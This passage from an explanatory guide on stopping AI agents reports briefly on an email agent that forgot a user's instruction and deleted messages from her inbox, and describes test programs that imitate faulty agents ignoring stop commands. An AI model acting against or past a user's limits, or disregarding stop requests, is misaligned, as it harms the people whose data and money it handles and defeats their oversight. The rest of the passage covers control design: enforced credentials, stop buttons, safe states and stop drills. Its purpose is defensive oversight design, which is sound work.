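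A person who wants to stop an agent can therefore act at several points, and each depends on something different:

| Method | Works only if |
|---|---|
| Ask the agent in a message | The model reads the message and follows it |
| Send a stop command | The software around the model recognises the command |
| End the agent's process | Someone can reach the computer, and no other copy or background job carries on |
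| Revoke the agent's credential | The email or payment service checks the credential before every action |

Only the first method relies on the model's judgment, so it is the least suitable for an agent already ignoring instructions. The second is more reliable, but a frightened user has to remember the right words. A large red button would be better than a list of phrases. Stop commands may also miss background programs that the agent has started. OpenClaw tells users to ask the agent to end these, which again relies on the model.

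Revoking the credential works even if the agent's software has crashed or an attacker controls it. The payment company should therefore place its main stop control in the payment service, where a clerk can use any device to block the agent. The service should also reject the agent's payments already in its queue, or they will still go out.

Yan concludes from the incident that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced limit, and that a person may intervene too late once an agent is acting. Yue wanted only suggestions for that inbox, so the agent needed to read it but not delete anything. A read-only credential would have avoided both problems. The agent would still have forgotten her instruction, but the email service would have blocked every deletion.

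Afterwards, the agent wrote a rule into its memory file that it must show a plan and get approval before acting. This is an improvement because text in that file survives compaction, as Tom's Hardware notes, but the rule is still an instruction that the model can misread or ignore.

### How well people take over

The times in the harm formula depend on the person who has to respond, and people tend to respond less well as the system they supervise improves. Hsu and colleagues cite research going back to Lisanne Bainbridge's analysis of the supervisor's role in automated work, experiments on complacency, and studies of drivers prompted to take over from an automated car. They conclude that a person who monitors a competent system becomes slow and disengaged, and tends to approve things by reflex.

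They give no takeover times or error rates. Figures from driving would be a poor substitute for the company's own, because a driver is already at the controls and watching the road, while the clerk on duty may be in a meeting and has to find a laptop, log in and work out what the agent has been doing.

Part of the problem is that clerks get little practice at handling failures. If the payment agent fails once a year and five clerks take turns on duty, each clerk will handle a real failure about once every five years. Hsu and colleagues suggest requiring people to engage at set triggers, such as a particular hazard or a legal requirement. The company could have the clerk on duty resolve a few unusual invoices by hand every day to stay familiar with the screens and with what normal payments look like.

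People should still be able to stop an agent themselves. Ghanem gives them the authority to halt a system as a last resort, because every automated check inside it may be compromised. For example, the payment limits might all read the same corrupted record while a supplier on the phone tells the clerk that something is wrong. The automatic limit restricts the loss in the first minutes, and a person can then end an incident that the software does not recognise.

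### When stopping does harm

An agent that stops at the wrong moment can leave work half finished. To pay an invoice, for example, an agent must at least instruct the bank and then mark the invoice as paid. If someone stops the agent between these steps, the money is gone but the invoice still looks unpaid, and the agent may pay it again after a restart. Reversing the steps does not help, because a stop between them would then leave an unpaid invoice marked as paid.

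The usual solution is a third status, "pending", which the payment service gives the invoice before contacting the bank and changes to "paid" once the bank confirms. After a stop, a clerk compares the pending invoices with the bank statement. If the agent handles one payment at a time, there should be only one pending invoice.

Stopping software does not necessarily stop equipment. tl-elliptec's *The stop() command*, part of the documentation for a program that controls small motors, explains that the stop command skips the command queue so that it does not arrive too late. But a motor that has already received an instruction to move to a fixed position will complete the move, so anyone who reaches into the machine after pressing stop could still get hurt.

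In other cases, the harm comes from leaving things as they are. Suppose the power-line agent cuts off 2,000 homes for what should be 15 minutes, and an operator halts it after five. If the agent was supposed to reconnect the homes, they stay without power until someone does it by hand.

The agent therefore has to stop in a safe state, which is a condition in which harm does not grow, nobody has to intervene immediately, and people can find out which actions are complete. Article 14 of the EU AI Act also refers to a safe state in its requirement for a stop function. For the two agents, it could look like this:

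| | Payment agent | Power-line agent |
|---|---|---|
| New actions | The payment service refuses all of them | The control system refuses further cuts |
| Actions under way | Invoices stay "pending" until a clerk checks the bank's result | A separate timer reconnects the homes if the line has cooled |
| Remaining work | Unpaid invoices go to the clerk, earliest due date first | The operator takes over with the line's current load and temperature |
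| How long it lasts | Until the next invoice is due | Until the line begins to overheat again |

The last row is easy to overlook. A halted payment agent is safe at first, but if it is still halted three days later, the company owes late fees and some suppliers may be short of cash. The company needs enough people to pay the most urgent invoices by hand before then.

For agents that act without real-time approval, Hsu and colleagues want evidence of the whole sequence: halting dangerous actions, limiting damage, preserving important data, rolling back changes and recovering fully. The company has to preserve data before rolling back changes, because restoring yesterday's database to remove the agent's changes may also erase the record of which payments went wrong.

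### Running a stop drill

A drill shows whether the times in the harm formula are realistic. The company connects a test program to a copy of the payment service that cannot send real money. The program imitates a faulty agent and ignores every message, including instructions to stop. The clerk on duty knows that drills take place but not when.

In this example, the program sends one wrong €1,000 payment every 20 seconds.

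| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | The first wrong payment goes out |
| 14:01:30 | The software sends an alert |
| 14:03:00 | The clerk opens the alert |
| 14:04:30 | The clerk presses the stop button |
| 14:05:00 | The payment service refuses the next payment |

The stop took five minutes, and 15 payments worth €15,000 went out, one of them after the clerk had pressed the button. The total was only €5,000 below the company's €20,000 maximum. If the alert had also paused the agent automatically, it would have prevented ten of the payments, while a faster button could have prevented only one.

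The second part of the drill measures how much the company can undo. Suppose the clerk finds 14 of the 15 payments in the log and prepares a recall request for each. A test cannot show whether real recipients would return the money, so the company has to estimate this from past recalls. If 13 of the last 20 succeeded, it could expect to recover about €9,100 and lose €5,900. Fraudsters rarely return anything, so the company should not count on recalls when it sets its limits.

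Finally, the clerk restarts the agent. The tester checks that it pays each remaining invoice exactly once, including any that were pending when the stop took effect.

One drill on a quiet afternoon is weak evidence of how a stop would go on a Sunday night. The company should repeat the drill at different hours and with different people, and vary what goes wrong. In one drill, the usual clerk could be absent. In another, two copies of the agent could fail together, or the screen with the stop button could be unavailable. The company should use the slowest reasonable result in its calculations, not the average. Even if ten drills in a row stay within the maximum, the true failure rate could be as high as 26%.

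Drills can cause harm if test material stays in use afterward. In October 2011, ten months before its large loss, Knight tested its disaster recovery over a weekend with artificial data. On Monday morning, one of its trading desks was still using that data to quote prices, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. According to the SEC, Knight then added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist but did not consider more broadly whether its systems could stop erroneous orders. After each drill, the payment company should confirm that the test program is disconnected and the test invoices are removed before the real agent resumes work.
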